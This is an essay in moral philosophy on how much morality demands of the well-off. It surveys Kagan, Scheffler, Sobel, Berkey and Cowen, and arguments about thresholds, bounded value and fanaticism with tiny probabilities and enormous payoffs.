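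Case (2016) argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy) that satisficing and scalar views may only seem less demanding than Singer's, even though neither implies that it is wrong to keep some of one's disposable income. He distinguishes two accounts of what makes a theory demanding. On the requirements view, a theory is demanding if its requirements are burdensome. On the reasons view, it is demanding if it implies that we have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things.

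Case prefers the reasons view. He imagines an onerous law that everyone agrees is useless and nobody enforces, but nobody has bothered to repeal. Obeying the law would be a burden, but people have no serious reason to obey it, so it is hardly what philosophers have in mind when they worry that morality demands too much.

He then argues as follows:

1. Scalar consequentialism gives us as much reason not to murder for profit as maximizing consequentialism does.
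2. Maximizing consequentialism gives us a decisive reason not to murder for profit.
3. So scalar consequentialism gives us a decisive reason not to murder for profit.
4. It also gives us just as strong a reason to give all our spare income to famine relief.
5. So our reason to give away all that income is decisive too.

Scalar consequentialists can't easily deny premise 1. Critics call their theory too lenient because it ranks murder as worse than the alternatives but never forbids it. Norcross replies that an outcome's badness gives us as much reason to avoid it as the wrongness of producing it would. Case points out that if this is true of murder, it is also true of letting people starve.

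The argument also applies to satisficing consequentialism. Above the threshold for doing enough good, satisficing and scalar consequentialism both rank acts by how much good they do. Below it, satisficers call acts wrong, while scalar consequentialists call them very bad. If "wrong" and "very bad" have the same force here, the two theories can agree completely about what we have most reason to do.

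One might reply that wrongdoers deserve blame and ought to feel guilty, so a theory that calls fewer acts wrong is easier to live with. Case answers that this further assumes both that blame is fitting for wrong acts as such and that the fittingness of blame affects how demanding a theory is. A consequentialist can reject the first assumption. J. J. C. Smart, a maximizing utilitarian, thought we should ask only whom it would be useful to blame.

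Case also imagines two theories that agree exactly on how strong Sam's reasons are for doing something but disagree about whether he would deserve blame for not doing it. He suggests that if the theory that blames Sam seems more demanding, this may be because we see blame as unpleasant and so as an extra reason to act. But the theories are supposed to agree about all of Sam's reasons.

Case seems right that calling a sacrifice optional doesn't make it smaller or weaken the reasons for it. A donor afraid of losing their house will take little comfort in hearing that keeping it is not wrong, only far worse than giving it up. But his conclusion is limited, because satisficing and scalar theories do become less demanding if, for instance, they let people give their own interests extra weight. Premise 4 also relies on consequentialism. Someone who thinks the reason not to kill is stronger than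 the reason to save can stop talking about duties without accepting that keeping one's money is as bad as murder.

The opposite mistake is to think there is no reason to do something unless it is a duty. In *Why Philosophy?*, Chappell (2025) finds it striking that people think that because they have no obligation to do the most good, they have no reason to do more good rather than less.

### Beneficentrism

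Richard Yetter Chappell's softened version of utilitarianism, beneficentrism, avoids this mistake. In *Beneficentrism* (2021), he defined it as the claim that "promoting the general welfare is deeply important". He thinks nearly all of utilitarianism's important practical implications come from this claim, not from the parts people usually dispute.

A beneficentrist can reject most of those parts. They can believe that an act can be wrong even when it has the best results, that people may favour their own families, or that nobody has to do the most good possible. They can also value things other than welfare, as long as these don't make welfare unimportant by comparison. But they can't reject the idea that numbers matter, and that helping people immensely is therefore immensely important.

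Beneficentrism is a weaker version of utilitarianism, so it is at least as likely to be true. Chappell calls it "theoretically very tame", but he thinks accepting it would change a lot, because most people do not treat the general welfare as an especially important goal. He suspects that thinking in terms of obligations encourages them to aim for a bare minimum, such as not murdering anyone.

It is less clear how much the view requires. A commenter on *Beneficentrism* suggested that other values might crowd out helping people, since everyone has limited time and energy. Chappell could answer that helping would then get less weight than it deserves, but that depends on how much weight "deeply important" implies. Two people could accept the definition and give very different amounts. Chappell mentions donating 10% of one's income as an easy way to do an extraordinary amount of good, but this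 figure doesn't follow from the definition.

Chappell also thought it impossible to deny beneficentrism "while retaining basic moral decency", and asked whether anyone disagreed. Lele (2024) disagrees in *In defence of moral laxity*, arguing that our obligations are to the people we deal with directly, such as family, friends, co-workers and perhaps neighbours. By then the definition had become stronger, adding that promoting the general welfare should be among one's central life projects. One can reject this addition and still accept the original definition, since something can be deeply important without being a central project in everyone's life. Even so, Lele's objection shows that a thesis much softer than utilitarianism can still be too radical for some thoughtful people.

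### Which softened versions are likelier?

Consider a reader who is unsure how much people with money to spare ought to give. These are her credences:

| What they owe | Credence |
|---|---|
| Less than 10% of income | 0.4 |
| Exactly 10% | 0.1 |
| More than 10%, but less than the radical demand | 0.3 |
| The radical demand | 0.2 |

Her credence that they owe at least 10% is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6, three times her credence of 0.2 in the radical demand. But her credence that they owe exactly 10% is only 0.1, half as high as for the radical demand. She would be mistaken to reject the radical demand as unlikely and settle on exactly 10% because it sounded safer.

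A good argument for the radical demand also supports the weakening, but it counts against the rival. Suppose a new argument doubles her credence in the radical demand to 0.4, and her credences in the alternatives to it shrink in proportion. Her credence in "at least 10%" rises to 0.7, while her credence in "exactly 10%" falls to 0.075.

The rival thesis has a low probability here partly because it is so precise. If she thinks there is a 0.35 chance that people owe between 5% and 15%, this looser moderate thesis is more likely than the radical one.

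A weakened thesis is more likely to be true because it claims less. A very weak thesis, such as that people ought to give away at least a penny, is likelier still, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do with their salary. Anyone who weakens a thesis should therefore check that it still answers their original question.

### Being half sure and believing in half

Having a middling credence in a radical thesis is different from fully believing a middling thesis. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.5 that insects matter more in total than humans, and thinks that if they don't, they feel nothing and don't matter at all. Another is certain that insects matter half as much in total as humans. The first person thinks the second's view is almost certainly false. If researchers proved that insects feel nothing, the first would drop the radical thesis, while the second would have to admit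 having been wrong.

Averages can hide the difference. Suppose the reader with the four credences takes "less than 10%" to mean about 2%, the range above 10% to mean about 30%, and the radical demand to mean 80%. The average of the four amounts weighted by her credences is about 27%. That figure might help her decide how much to give, but it isn't what she believes people owe. She thinks there is an even chance that they owe 10% or less, and a 0.2 chance that they owe 80%.

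Someone who concludes that a view is true because it lies between two opposing views commits the middle-ground fallacy. Suppose two historians disagree about which of two men wrote an unsigned letter, so one dates it to 1750 and the other to 1850. A reader who chooses 1800 because it is halfway between those dates has picked a year when, according to both historians, neither man could have written the letter.

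The fallacy is tempting because the truth often does lie between the extremes. The reader might be quite confident that people owe more than nothing and less than the radical thesis demands. But this range contains many answers, and her confidence that one of them is right gives her little reason to choose 10% in particular.

People can also arrive at a moderate view by confusing a weaker version of a radical thesis with a claim that contradicts it. For example, they may begin with good reasons to think that everyone with money to spare should give at least a tenth, and end up believing that a tenth is enough. Those reasons might show that giving less is wrong, but to show that no one has to give more, they would need an argument that morality limits how much people have to give.

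## Can limits on what morality demands be defended?

Most moral philosophers believe that there is some limit to what morality can demand, but many have never argued for one. In *The limits of morality*, Shelly Kagan (1989) grants that the view that there is no limit seems outrageously extreme and that nobody lives by it, but he maintains that "it is true". He tries to show that people who believe in a limit cannot explain it.

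### Moderates, extremists and minimalists

Kagan calls the usual view of morality moderate. Moderates think that morality sometimes requires sacrifices, such as ruining one's clothes to save a child from a pond. They also believe in options, which often allow people to do less than the most good if they prefer, and in constraints, which forbid acts such as killing an innocent person even when this would do the most good.

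An extremist, in Kagan's sense, thinks that we must always do whatever has the best results. A minimalist thinks that morality requires less than the moderate says. One clear example is an egoist who would let the child drown to keep his shoes dry. Eriksson (1991), in a Swedish review of the book, explains that Kagan hardly needs to define minimalism because he uses it only as a threat to moderates. Moderates can't use an argument for options if it would also let people ignore the drowning child or kill for profit.

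### Why cost is not enough

The natural defence of options is that doing the most good would often require too much sacrifice from the agent. Eriksson describes two problems that Kagan finds with this defence. One concerns the reason to save a drowning child. Moderates agree that the good a rescue does is a reason to carry it out when it is easy. That reason presumably remains when the rescue requires a large sacrifice, so moderates have to explain why it stops being decisive.

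The other problem is that appealing to cost seems to excuse too much. Suppose I needn't spend a million kronor to save a stranger's life. May I then murder a stranger to get a million kronor? Saving the first stranger and sparing the second would each leave me a million kronor worse off than the alternative. If the size of that cost justifies letting the first stranger die, it ought to justify killing the second.

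Moderates will say that killing is worse than letting die. Kagan asks what the difference is, and considers the idea that a killer interferes with the course of events while a bystander does not. One possible test of harm is whether the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. By this test, a king who cuts his eldest son's throat hasn't harmed him, because without the king the son would never have been born. A second test is whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had not existed at the time of the act. But if the second son inherits everything and lets the third son starve, this test counts that as harm, because the third son would have inherited if the second had not existed. A final test is whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had not acted as he did. But a drowning woman would have been better off if a bystander had not stayed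 on the shore, so this test counts every failure to rescue as a harm.

The failure of three definitions is weak evidence that there is nothing to define. After Gettier published his counterexamples, philosophers could not say what knowledge is, but few concluded that nobody knows anything. Kagan's other questions are harder to dismiss. He asks why the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally, and why morality should forbid each person to kill rather than require everyone to minimize the number of killings. If two murderers will each kill someone unless I kill one innocent person, the moderate says I must not kill that person, even though two people will then be murdered instead of one.

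*Précis of The limits of morality* (Kagan, 1991) summarises Kagan's book and was published with comments by Frances Kamm, Dan Brock and Michael Slote, and his replies. Kamm has defended constraints by arguing that they make each of us more inviolable, because others may kill us for fewer purposes. Kagan replied that constraints also make each of us less saveable, because others may do less to rescue us. Suppose five people are about to be murdered and you could prevent it by killing a sixth. Someone who doesn't know which of the six she is has a five in six chance of dying if you respect the constraint against killing, and a one in six chance if you break it.

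Kamm can reply that inviolability concerns what others may do to a person, whatever her chances of survival. That is fair, but it makes inviolability so similar to the constraint that it is hard to see how inviolability could explain the constraint.

### Scheffler's multiplier

Samuel Scheffler tried to defend options without constraints. His *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) gives each agent a prerogative to care about their own projects more than an impartial observer would. Kagan found Scheffler's wording garbled and restated the idea in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*. In his version, an agent may multiply their own gains and losses by any number up to M, so they may choose an act that is worse overall as long as others lose no more than M times what the agent gains.

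Suppose a life is worth 1,000 units of welfare, M is 200, and a donor with a high salary can save one life with each $5,000 gift. Her first gift this year would lower her own welfare by 2 units, the second by 3, the third by 4, and so on, because she gives up the things she values least first. She may count her loss from the first gift as at most 2 × 200 = 400 units, which is less than the 1,000 at stake, so she must make it. Her losses from the second and third gifts count for at most 600 and 800, so she must make those too. Her loss from the fourth can count for 5 × 200 = 1,000, so she may stop after the third. She owes $15,000 and may give more.

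The words "up to" mean that Scheffler's donor may use the whole multiplier or none of it, which avoids difficulties in two other views. Kagan had complained that Thomas Nagel treated reasons to pursue one's own projects as sometimes outweighing reasons to help, which leaves unexplained why anyone may choose the sacrifice. Another philosopher, David Heyd, said that the two kinds of reason cannot be compared in strength, which leaves unexplained why anyone must save a life when doing so requires no sacrifice. Scheffler's donor may choose the sacrifice because she need not use the multiplier, and she must help when the sacrifice is trivial because even the whole multiplier won't excuse her.

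But the formula does not distinguish between harm the agent does and harm she allows. On the figures above, $10,000 is worth 5 units to the donor, since that is what her first two gifts would cost. The formula therefore permits her to keep the money rather than save a single stranger, which most people would accept. But if she would gain 5 units by inheriting $10,000, it also permits her to kill her rich uncle for it. Kagan points out that lowering M won't help, because any M low enough to forbid the killing would also require her to pay to save the stranger.

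In Scheffler's 1992 reply, as Berkey (2012) describes it in *Against Moderate Morality*, people could still do harm when that would be best overall, but they could not give their own projects extra weight to justify doing harm. This protects the uncle, but it does so by treating doing harm differently from allowing it, a distinction the prerogative was meant to avoid. According to the chapter summaries on PhilPeople, Kagan's book likewise argues that any theory with options but no constraints must assume some such distinction or accept intolerable results.

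Berkey adds that Scheffler needs more than a person's devotion to a project to justify giving it extra weight, since Scheffler himself agreed that morality need not make room for the projects of a sadist who tortures prisoners for a living.

Scheffler's own justification is that morality should reflect people's natural tendency to care about their projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial importance. Kagan objects that people's tendency to do something doesn't make it permissible, and that a morality that fully reflected how much people care about their own affairs would be egoism. He suggests that Scheffler might add that a requirement must be able to motivate the people it applies to, but in his book he rejects this defence too. He thinks we would be moved to help distant victims if we pictured them as vividly as we would a man starving in our living room. Eriksson objects that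 picturing our own losses vividly would pull us the other way. This seems right, but it shows only that the argument from motivation is inconclusive.

The multiplier therefore gives moderates a coherent account of how options could work. It doesn't give them a reason to believe in options.

### 999 lives and 1,000

Most moderates also think that a constraint no longer holds when enough is at stake, a view called threshold deontology. Otherwise they would have to forbid causing one person mild discomfort to save a million lives. Critics, notably Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander, say that any threshold is arbitrary. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd 2018) reports Alexander's worry that thresholds have no connection with the theory they are meant to save and only protect it from counterexamples.

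Suppose one may torture an innocent person to save 1,000 lives, but not to save 999. The thousandth life is worth no more than any of the others, so it seems strange that saving it could make a terrible wrong permissible.

It is less strange that one more person can make the difference if the constraint is a very strong reason that other reasons can outweigh. If the reason not to torture is as strong as the reason to save 999.5 people, it is outweighed by the reason to save 1,000 people but not by the reason to save 999. Torturing someone to save 999 people would then be only slightly worse than the alternative. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* takes a similar approach to the question of which beings matter morally and how much. It attributes large differences between beings on opposite sides of a threshold to their distance from it.

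This explains how one life can matter, but nobody believes that the reason not to torture is worth exactly 999.5 lives. Moderates can appeal to vagueness. *Vague Value* describes cases in which something morally relevant comes in degrees and there is a threshold, but no precise degree seems to mark it. Similarly, no exact number of hairs makes a man bald, yet some men clearly are bald and others clearly aren't. Ten lives might clearly be too few to justify torture and a million clearly enough, with 999 and 1,000 both in the unclear range between them. A critic might argue that because one life never makes a difference, if a million lives are enough then so is one. This is the same mistake as arguing that everyone is bald because one hair never makes a difference.

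If the threshold is vague, moderates don't have to explain why it is exactly 1,000, but they still have to explain why it is around 1,000 rather than around twenty. They have only their intuitions to go on, and the experiments on framing suggest that intuitions about intermediate cases are the easiest to shift. Still, people often know that one consideration outweighs another without being able to say how much of one would offset the other. Someone can reasonably turn down a job because of the commute without knowing how many minutes would have been acceptable. So the charge of arbitrariness doesn't refute threshold deontology, though it should make moderates less confident about where the threshold lies.

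The same is true of limits on giving. Tomas thought that people may stop giving once their lifetime sacrifice becomes very large. He has to explain why there is such a point, but he doesn't have to name the exact dollar amount.

### Demanding for whom?

Moderates often argue that the extremist's view must be false because it demands too much. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the Demandingness Objection*, divides the argument into two premises, that a given moral view demands too much of us and that any view that does so is mistaken. David Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, asks what moderates count as a demand when they say a view demands too much.

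Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Joe could live a decent but reduced life with the other. Consequentialism requires him to give Sally a kidney, and many people find that too demanding. Suppose Joe would lose 20 units of welfare from the operation and Sally would lose 100 by dying. Sally could complain that she would lose far more under the moderate view, which lets Joe refuse, than Joe would lose under consequentialism.

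The moderate will say that Sally has misunderstood the objection, which is about what a theory requires people to give up, not what it allows to happen to them. But this reply assumes that the losses a theory requires matter more than the losses it allows, which consequentialists deny. Anyone who accepts that assumption has rejected consequentialism before considering how much it demands, and anyone who doesn't has no reason to think that consequentialism demands more than its rivals. Sobel concludes that the objection can't be a basic reason to reject consequentialism, though there may be other reasons.

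Sobel considers several ways to defend such limits. One is that "demand" simply means "require". But if the burdens a theory requires people to bear matter no more than other burdens, a theory could demand more in this sense and still be better because it burdens people less overall. Another is that consequentialism's demands are constant, leaving a conscientious person no free weekends, but Sally's illness leaves her none either.

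Common morality can also require enormous sacrifices. It forbids Sally to take Joe's kidney by force, although she will die without it, and hardly anyone calls this too demanding. *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* notes that in many possible worlds common morality might be extremely demanding. For instance, in a world where most people could survive only by taking organs from the unwilling, it would require most people to die.

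In *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, Tedesco (2011) describes how a critic might answer Sobel. The critic could admit that the objection depends on a distinction between the burdens morality requires and those it permits, but deny that the distinction needs further defence. This would break Kagan's rule against distinctions that nothing deeper explains, but Brad Hooker holds that some moral convictions are credible without supporting argument. If this is one of them, asking the critic to justify it begs the question in turn.

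Tedesco doesn't accept this answer. He thinks Greene's brain scans show that moral intuitions are largely products of evolution and culture, so we shouldn't rely on them without a deeper justification. This is the weakest part of his case. Scans of people judging trolley cases provide little evidence about whether Joe owes Sally a kidney, and Berker's objections apply here too.

The critic's answer therefore partly succeeds. A person can reasonably believe that Joe may refuse because he would be giving up something of his own, without having a theory that explains this. But the answer also concedes Sobel's main point, that the distinction counts against consequentialism and the complaint about how much consequentialism demands adds nothing. In a later article, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel still accepts his earlier argument and says that a successful objection must explain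 which costs are especially demanding.

The blog post *Care and demandingness* raises a related doubt, because nobody reasons like this about other subjects. A gruelling treatment doesn't make a diagnosis less likely to be correct. Moderates can reply that obligations differ from illnesses, because calling something an obligation partly means that others may hold us to it. Sobel mentions that Stephen Darwall understands the demandingness objection this way, as a worry about what we can reasonably demand of one another. On that reading, a sacrifice could be worth making even if nobody had the standing to insist on it. But the reasons for the sacrifice might be just as strong as before, as Case argued about satisficing.

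### Do well-off people judge sacrifice reliably?

If moderates must rely on the intuition that people may refuse to help, it matters where that intuition comes from. Braddock argues that the known causes of such intuitions are unreliable, and that any other causes probably wouldn't make them reliable either. Berkey (2016), in *The demandingness of morality*, raises a similar objection to Scheffler and to Richard Miller, whose Principle of Sympathy also limits what people owe. He thinks both defend moderate demands with intuitions we have strong grounds to distrust.

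The belief that people may keep their money is suspect because well-off people would probably hold it whether or not it was true. The fact that it benefits them isn't enough to discredit it, since an enslaved woman's belief that slavery was wrong also served her interests.

The judgment that Timmerman's Lisa may go to the theatre once in her life is harder to dismiss, although readers may see themselves in her. Braddock's claim about the remaining causes is also hard to establish, because doing so requires knowing roughly what those causes are. Even if he is right about all of them, he has only removed an objection to extremism. An extremist would still have to show that the reason to do good is decisive however great the sacrifice.

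### Moderate principles in an unequal world

Berkey's dissertation makes a stronger argument because it grants moderates their principles. He separates two claims that moderates usually treat as one: that people need not always give everyone's interests equal weight, and that, in the world as it is, morality requires little more of well-off people than common sense says it does. The first is about the content of morality and the second is about what that content implies in particular circumstances, so someone could be right about the first and wrong about the second.

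Scheffler's donor shows how this can happen. Keep her multiplier at 200, and change only how much good her money does:

| Lives saved by each $5,000 gift | She may stop when the next gift would cost her | What she owes this year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 units | $15,000 |
| 2 | 10 units | $40,000 |
| 5 | 25 units | $115,000 |

A principle that lets her count her own interests two hundred times over still requires her to give $115,000 in a year if each gift saves five people. Lowering the multiplier to 50 in the first row would raise what she owes from $15,000 to $90,000. Moderates could raise the multiplier until she owed only what she already gives, but then they would be choosing the principle to fit the conclusion. Berkey objects to this, and holds that moderates must support their principles on other grounds and then find out what they imply.

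Berkey's own argument about justice starts from the moderates' view that everyone's interests matter equally from an impartial standpoint. If they accept this, they should agree that a just society would guarantee everyone at least a sufficient share of its resources. Berkey adds a principle he calls "Injustice entails Obligations": if a society is unjust, its members must together do what would make it just. He argues that even if we consider only the United States and only this minimum, the principle requires much more of typical well-off people than they now believe they owe.

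One argument for limiting what the well-off must give is that the super-rich should pay instead. Berkey answers that ending serious deprivation would take a large part of their income. He also argues that any good reason for making them pay nearly all the cost would support a more equal distribution generally, which would cost the merely well-off a great deal too. Another argument is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Berkey answers that a shared duty can only consist of duties that each person has. He also rejects the excuse that a donor would fall behind other well-off people who gave nothing.

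I expect moderates to resist the move from a shared duty to large individual ones, and Liam Murphy gives them an argument. He thinks it unfair to make people take up burdens that others have wrongly refused. If everyone well-off contributed, each might owe fairly little, and Murphy thinks no one owes more than that even when the others do nothing. But suppose two children are drowning and two adults are standing by. One adult walks away. The other can easily save both children, and it would be monstrous for her to save one and leave because she had done her half. Fairness may limit what people owe when helping requires a large sacrifice, but it can't be the only thing that determines what they owe.

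Berkey's conclusion therefore seems right at least in this form: accepting moderate principles gives well-off people no assurance that they are doing enough.

### Defences that do not begin with the size of the sacrifice

Moderates do better when they explain why people may keep certain things for themselves. In *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, Cullity (2018) argues that concern for others, respect and cooperation each raise a problem of demandingness, and that the same kind of argument solves all three. The argument about concern is roughly this. We save people's lives partly so that they can have friendships, music and other things that make life worth living. But we have no duty to help people get what it would be wrong for them to have. If it were wrong to live a life with room for friendship and music, other people's interest in such a life could not require us to save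 them. So it can't be wrong to live one.

This argument doesn't depend on a multiplier or assume that required costs matter more than permitted ones, so Sobel's objection doesn't apply to it. An extremist can reply that friendship is permissible for the person we save, who may have nothing to give, but wrong for someone who could be saving lives instead. That reply has some force, particularly when applied to expensive pleasures. It is harder to accept for friendship as a whole, because someone who would drop you whenever a stranger needed her time more is hardly a friend.

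Another defence starts from ownership and addresses Kagan's original challenge to justify options and constraints together. The philosopher Fiona Woollard has argued that if my body really belongs to me, others may not damage it for their own purposes (a constraint), and I need not always put it at their disposal (an option). Kagan's book anticipates part of this argument. Eriksson reports that Kagan distinguishes a thin right, which only forbids others to force me to give something up, from a full right, which also leaves me morally free to keep it. Kagan thinks moderates can't just assume that our rights are full ones.

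The assumption seems reasonable for bodies. If Joe had to give up a kidney, then part of his liver, then his bone marrow, whenever a stranger needed them more, his body would belong to him only in the sense that he was the one who had to give it away. The argument is much weaker for money. People need to control some property to have a life of their own, but a surgeon can give away half her salary and still have a life of her own.

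These defences give moderates a reason to reject the claim that we must always do the most good, and they protect Joe's kidney and Lisa's friendships fairly well. But they do little to justify the ordinary spending that most moderates also want to protect. A moderate who relies on them should expect the limit on required giving to be well above a tenth for people with money to spare.

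## Can numbers matter without deciding everything?

Even people who think morality can demand only so much usually agree that it is better to save more lives than fewer. Once they accept that numbers matter, it becomes hard to say when numbers should no longer determine what to do.

In the podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared the problem to a train going to "crazy town". At one stop, passengers conclude that preventing human extinction matters more than anything else, because so many people could live in the future. Some of Cotra's colleagues got off before that stop and others stayed on, and she thought there might be further stops.

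In *A Series Of Unprincipled Exceptions* (2015), Scott Alexander hesitates over an argument about animals that he heard from Buck, one of a group of effective altruists he had met, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Most people think that animals matter less than humans but not infinitely less, and they expect animal welfare to be one moderately important cause among many. Alexander found it hard to choose weights that give this result. He estimated that if a thousand chickens matter as much as one human, the suffering of chickens alone is probably within a factor of ten of all human suffering. With slightly different weights, animals either hardly count or count for more than everything else.

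His estimate is shakier than the dilemma. About 25 billion chickens and 8 billion people are alive at any time. If a thousand chickens matter as much as one person, all those chickens count as 25 million people, or 0.3% of humanity, so the estimate holds only if a chicken's life contains far more suffering, relative to its moral weight, than a person's. By headcount alone, the two totals are within a factor of ten of each other if one person matters as much as somewhere between one and about thirty chickens. That is a fairly wide range, though few people would choose a weight inside it. But a donor mainly needs to know how much suffering a dollar prevents, and chickens may be so cheap to help that a dollar spent on them prevents more suffering, even if their total is much smaller.

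Buck pointed out that effective altruists had already accepted something similar. Art museums and school music programmes at home lost nearly all claim on their donations once they cared about starving foreigners. Alexander replied that he had never completely let anyone into his circle of concern. He would lend his brother money but wouldn't give him exactly half of what he owned. He decided to spend some of his resources on each new circle, animals included, and hold back the rest for the sake of his sanity, though he doubted he could defend this in principle.

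### Cowen's four conditions

In *Getting on a different train*, Peter McLaughlin (2022) suspects that anyone committed to weighing everyone's experiences and preferences impartially cannot consistently stop short of the extreme conclusions, since these seem to need no further premises. For example, the philosopher Thomas Hurka imagined a button that, on each press, has a 51% chance of doubling all the welfare in existence and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press raises expected welfare by 2%, so someone who maximises it will keep pressing. After ten presses, expected welfare is about 22% higher, but the chance that anything still exists is about 1 in 840.

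McLaughlin bases his case on a proof by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, starts from the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that Parfit's vast world of lives barely worth living is better than his smaller, happier one. Cowen argues that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. It ranks every possible outcome against every other.
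2. Total welfare is one of the things that make an outcome better.
3. No single value can always outweigh all the others just by being present in a large enough amount.
4. Extra welfare never shrinks to almost nothing in importance, however much welfare there already is.

Suppose world A has plenty of art, justice and dignity, and world B has almost none. The first two conditions imply that we can compare B with A however many happy lives we add to B, and that B's score rises with each addition. The third implies that in at least one case like this, B's score never exceeds A's. But a rising sequence of real numbers with a fixed upper limit must converge, so the increases eventually become smaller than any positive amount we choose. That contradicts the fourth condition.

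The table below shows both outcomes, with A scoring 1,000 and the first happy life in B adding 0.0009. In the second column, every later life adds the same amount. In the third, n lives together score 900n/(n + 1,000,000), which never reaches 900.

| Happy lives in B | Score if each life counts equally | Score with a ceiling of 900 | Worth of the next life under the ceiling, compared with the first |
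|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 900 | 450 | A quarter |
| 9 million | 8,100 | 810 | A hundredth |
| 99 million | 89,100 | 891 | A ten-thousandth |
| 999 million | 899,100 | 899.1 | A millionth |

If each life counts equally, B becomes better than A at about 1.1 million lives, and from then on its lack of art, justice and dignity makes no difference to which world is better. With the ceiling, A is always better, but once B has 999 million people, another million happy lives add only about as much value as the first single life did.

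The proof assumes that real numbers can represent the ranking. Someone could instead put dignity before welfare, the way a dictionary sorts words by first letter before second, so that welfare only breaks ties. But then the slightest loss of dignity would outweigh any gain in welfare, which is at least as extreme as the conclusion they wanted to avoid.

One could also put a ceiling only on the value of adding new people. Cowen answers with cases in which everyone already exists. A windfall could make twenty million people extremely happy, or it could make everyone's chair very slightly more comfortable. If the population is large enough, the better chairs produce more total welfare. In another case, Prometheus faces two hundred million years of torture, but if enough people have to sit on slightly worse chairs, their total discomfort is greater than his suffering.

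McLaughlin concludes that once utilitarian calculations enter a moral theory, no principle can stop them from overriding everything else. That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because the proof concerns unlimited amounts of welfare. If each life in the example counted for a billionth as much, B would need about ten thousand times as many people as have ever lived to win. A person could therefore give welfare that weight and never face a real choice in which it overrode everything else.

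McLaughlin can answer that the real stakes may be just as large. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that, if there is even a 1% chance of a future containing 10<sup>52</sup> happy lives, cutting the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Giving welfare a small weight offers little protection against numbers this large.

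### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Bostrom's claim multiplies an enormous payoff by a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that multiplying this way creates a difficulty. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

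Each trade looks excellent on its own, but after 693 trades the ticket is slightly more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, it is good for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years of life but has a probability below 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night when it fails.

Anyone who ranks gambles like these has to accept one of three things:

- **Recklessness:** however good a sure thing is, an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite payoff is better. Other philosophers call this fanaticism.
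- **Timidity:** sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Intransitivity:** one ticket can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first is not better than the third.

If timidity is false, the devil can always find a payoff large enough to make the next small drop in probability worth accepting. A finite number of these drops can take the probability from 1 to any positive number, however small. So if "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness.

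Giving up transitivity lets someone accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. However, the devil could then charge her a penny to have the first ticket back, and repeat the whole cycle until she ran out of pennies. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this option, but they think it fair to take it more seriously given how bad the other two are.

### Bounded value

The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose n years of happy life are worth n/(n + 1,000), so that a thousand years are worth half the maximum. Someone who maximises expected value on this scale accepts six trades and stops with a 99.4% chance of a million years. A seventh trade would lower her chance by 0.1%, and no number of extra years could make up for that. Stopping there seems sensible, and the upper limit also keeps welfare from swamping other values in Cowen's problem.

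*Moral Weight Doesn't Accrue Linearly*, an online post, applies the idea to animals. If each additional chicken adds less value than the one before, the total may never reach the value of one human, however many chickens there are. The post points out that we think it is worse for a species to fall from 1,000 members to none than from 1,001,000 to 1,000,000. But this may show only that we value the survival of species. A chicken in pain doesn't suffer less because there are a million others. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful that further years of bad life become less bad as they add up.

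They also show that a limit has strange implications when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose 10<sup>10</sup> happy years would take you almost to the maximum value, and you must choose between two bets on a fair coin. On heads, the first bet gives you 10<sup>10</sup> happy years and the second gives you 10<sup>80</sup>. On tails, the first gives you an hour of misery and the second gives you an hour and one second. On this view you should take the first bet, because the extra second of misery outweighs the nearly 10<sup>80</sup> extra years of happiness.

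Another of their cases counts against timidity in general. A machine will save 1,000 lives if a certain raffle ticket wins, which has a 10% chance of happening. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. That is surely an improvement. She then offers to raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998, with the chance of a fault still at 1%. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> people and saves nobody if the fault occurs. Each change looked like an improvement, but a timid theory will imply, in some case of this kind, that the final machine is no better than the original.

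Another timid approach is to ignore very small probabilities. This doesn't affect ordinary bets, but it gives absurd results near the cut-off. If a chance of saving 10<sup>80</sup> lives fell just below the cut-off, it would be no better than a very slightly higher chance of saving one life.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of bringing trillions of blissful lives into existence. According to fanaticism, the gamble is better if the payoff is large enough, however tiny the chance. Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are bad enough that we should accept such gambles.

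People who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive trades. They must also either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or treat similar gambles inconsistently. For example, someone might prefer an even chance of saving three lives to saving one for certain, but prefer saving a billion for certain to an even chance of saving three billion, although the two choices differ only in scale.

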